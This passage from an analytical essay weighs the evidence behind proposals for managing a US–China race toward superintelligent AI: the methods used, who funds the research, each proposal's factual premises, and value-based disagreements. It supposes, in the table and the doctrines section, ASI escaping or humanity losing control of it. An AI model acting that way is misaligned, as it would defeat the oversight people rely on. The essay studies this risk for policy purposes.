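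The simulation can still show how much China would gain by catching up, but it provides no evidence that China will catch up. By contrast, Gallo and colleagues' counts would remain useful even if their explanation turned out to be wrong.

### Games, analogies, scenarios and exercises

The proposals rely on methods that mostly clarify an argument without testing it. A formal game shows what follows from its assumptions and which of them matter most. For instance, the results of AI race models depend heavily on whether the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. But the models can't show which assumptions hold for the United States and China.

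Cold War analogies can show that a policy is possible. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement gave American and Soviet ships rules for avoiding collisions. Asia Society cites it as a precedent for shared procedures on AI incidents, because the two sides signed it expecting to remain adversaries. But a ship is visible and has a known owner, while nobody may know at first who sent a runaway AI agent. The Cold War also offers precedents for almost every policy, including crash programmes, deterrence and arms control, so the conclusion can depend on which precedent an analyst chooses.

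Rong and Hu doubt that nuclear deterrence is a good analogy for AGI. They expect AGI weapons to spread more easily than nuclear ones and to favour whoever strikes first. They also see a dilemma in using AGI as a deterrent, because the threat is weaker if machines can't fire without human approval, but letting them do so means giving up human control over life and death.

Scenarios such as Plan A are useful for finding missing steps, because their authors have to say who does what and when, but they are much less useful for showing that a plan would work. If a plan has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the plan has about a 35% chance of success. Vivid details make a scenario more convincing, but they also add more things that could go wrong.

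Workshops and exercises show how particular people reason when they have to make a decision. RAND's exercises, for example, showed what potential advisers to the American government might recommend once AGI exists. But the participants didn't face the consequences of their recommendations, and the exercises reveal little about how Beijing would respond.

### Who writes and who pays

Organisations with a stake in the answer produce much of this research. AI companies have cited the race when asking for favourable policies, and RAND does much of its work for the US government. Groups that want to stop ASI also have a stake. MIRI, for example, wants a treaty that would need China's support. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements about AI risk, including a warning that AI could eventually cause human extinction. The quotations can be accurate and still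 give a poor idea of what most Chinese officials think. A fairer test would take every official statement on AI from a given period and count how many mention such risks.

Independent funding is only a limited safeguard. Danish, Italian and Hungarian institutions supported Gallo and colleagues, who conclude that the European Union is particularly well placed to bridge the two powers. Qian and Liu work at a university in Beijing and offer a strategy for China to catch up. These ties don't make the work wrong, but in both cases the advice goes well beyond the data.

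Few Chinese authors have much influence on the English-language debate. Nearly all the detailed proposals for managing a race come from people at American or British organisations, who therefore have to guess what Beijing fears and would accept. Some Chinese experts do publish in English. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, includes English essays on AI safety, AGI and military uses. Other work takes a long time to reach English readers. For example, a partial translation of Rong and Hu's article appeared a year after the original and contained errors.

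Including more Chinese authors would make these guesses better informed, though scholars at state universities have reasons not to contradict official policy. Combining methods is probably the best safeguard. The Carnegie Endowment's China programme combines Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data, so its conclusions are less likely to rest on an official's boast or a doubtful translation.

### What each proposal needs to be true

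| Proposal | Factual premises | How well the evidence supports them |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a lead | The lead is long enough to spend on safety, and the extra months would make AI much safer | Good for a lead of some months; little evidence on how much safety those months would buy |
| Sabotage deterrence | States can see a dangerous project in time, damage it badly and avoid a wider war | Weak on all three; large data centres are visible, but better algorithms aren't |
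| Resilience | Countries can survive and recover from whatever goes wrong | Fairly good for ordinary accidents and cyberattacks; none for ASI that escapes control |
| Verified limits | Inspectors can find hidden chips and work, compute remains a good guide to danger, and both governments are willing | Mixed on inspection; weaker on compute over time; very weak on willingness |
| Narrow safety cooperation | Both governments want to prevent some of the same harms and can share tests without giving away an advantage | Fairly good on shared interests; little evidence yet that either would use the new channel in a crisis |

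The proposals for narrow cooperation have the best-supported premises, partly because they are the least ambitious. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin, without being asked, that they favoured an international standard for evaluating safety, though his contacts also doubted that Washington would honour an agreement. Graylin thinks proposals to stop criminals and terrorists misusing AI have better prospects than proposals about losing control of it. Even if such cooperation succeeded, companies could still develop AI just as fast.

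### Why the facts would not settle the choice

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts experts by what they expect. Those who hold the "dominance" doctrine think that the first to build ASI will control it and could overpower everyone else. Those who hold the "extinction" doctrine agree about ASI's power but predict that humanity will lose control of it. Those who hold the "replacement" doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the military balance, and the main dangers they see include mass manipulation and extreme concentration of wealth. These are mostly disagreements about the future, and better evidence could narrow them.

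People who agree on every probability could still disagree about whether to race, because they may differ on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose racing brings a 10% chance of losing control of ASI and a 10% chance that a rival comes to dominate the world, while slowing down changes those chances to 4% and 25%. Someone who scores loss of control as 100 units of harm and a rival's dominance as 20 expects 12 units from racing and 9 from slowing down, so they should slow down. If they scored a rival's dominance as 80 instead, they would expect 18 units from racing and 24 from slowing down, so they should race. The expected harms are equal when a rival's dominance is 40% as bad as losing control.

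The scores also depend on who is judging. An American who fears Chinese dominance may be fairly comfortable with American dominance, a Chinese official may feel the opposite, and people elsewhere may see little difference. China Chatbot interviewed 24 people about open AI models in Southeast Asia and found that most saw the United States and China as superpowers making models their own countries couldn't control. Someone with that view could accept every estimate in the case for an American lead and still have little reason to want one.
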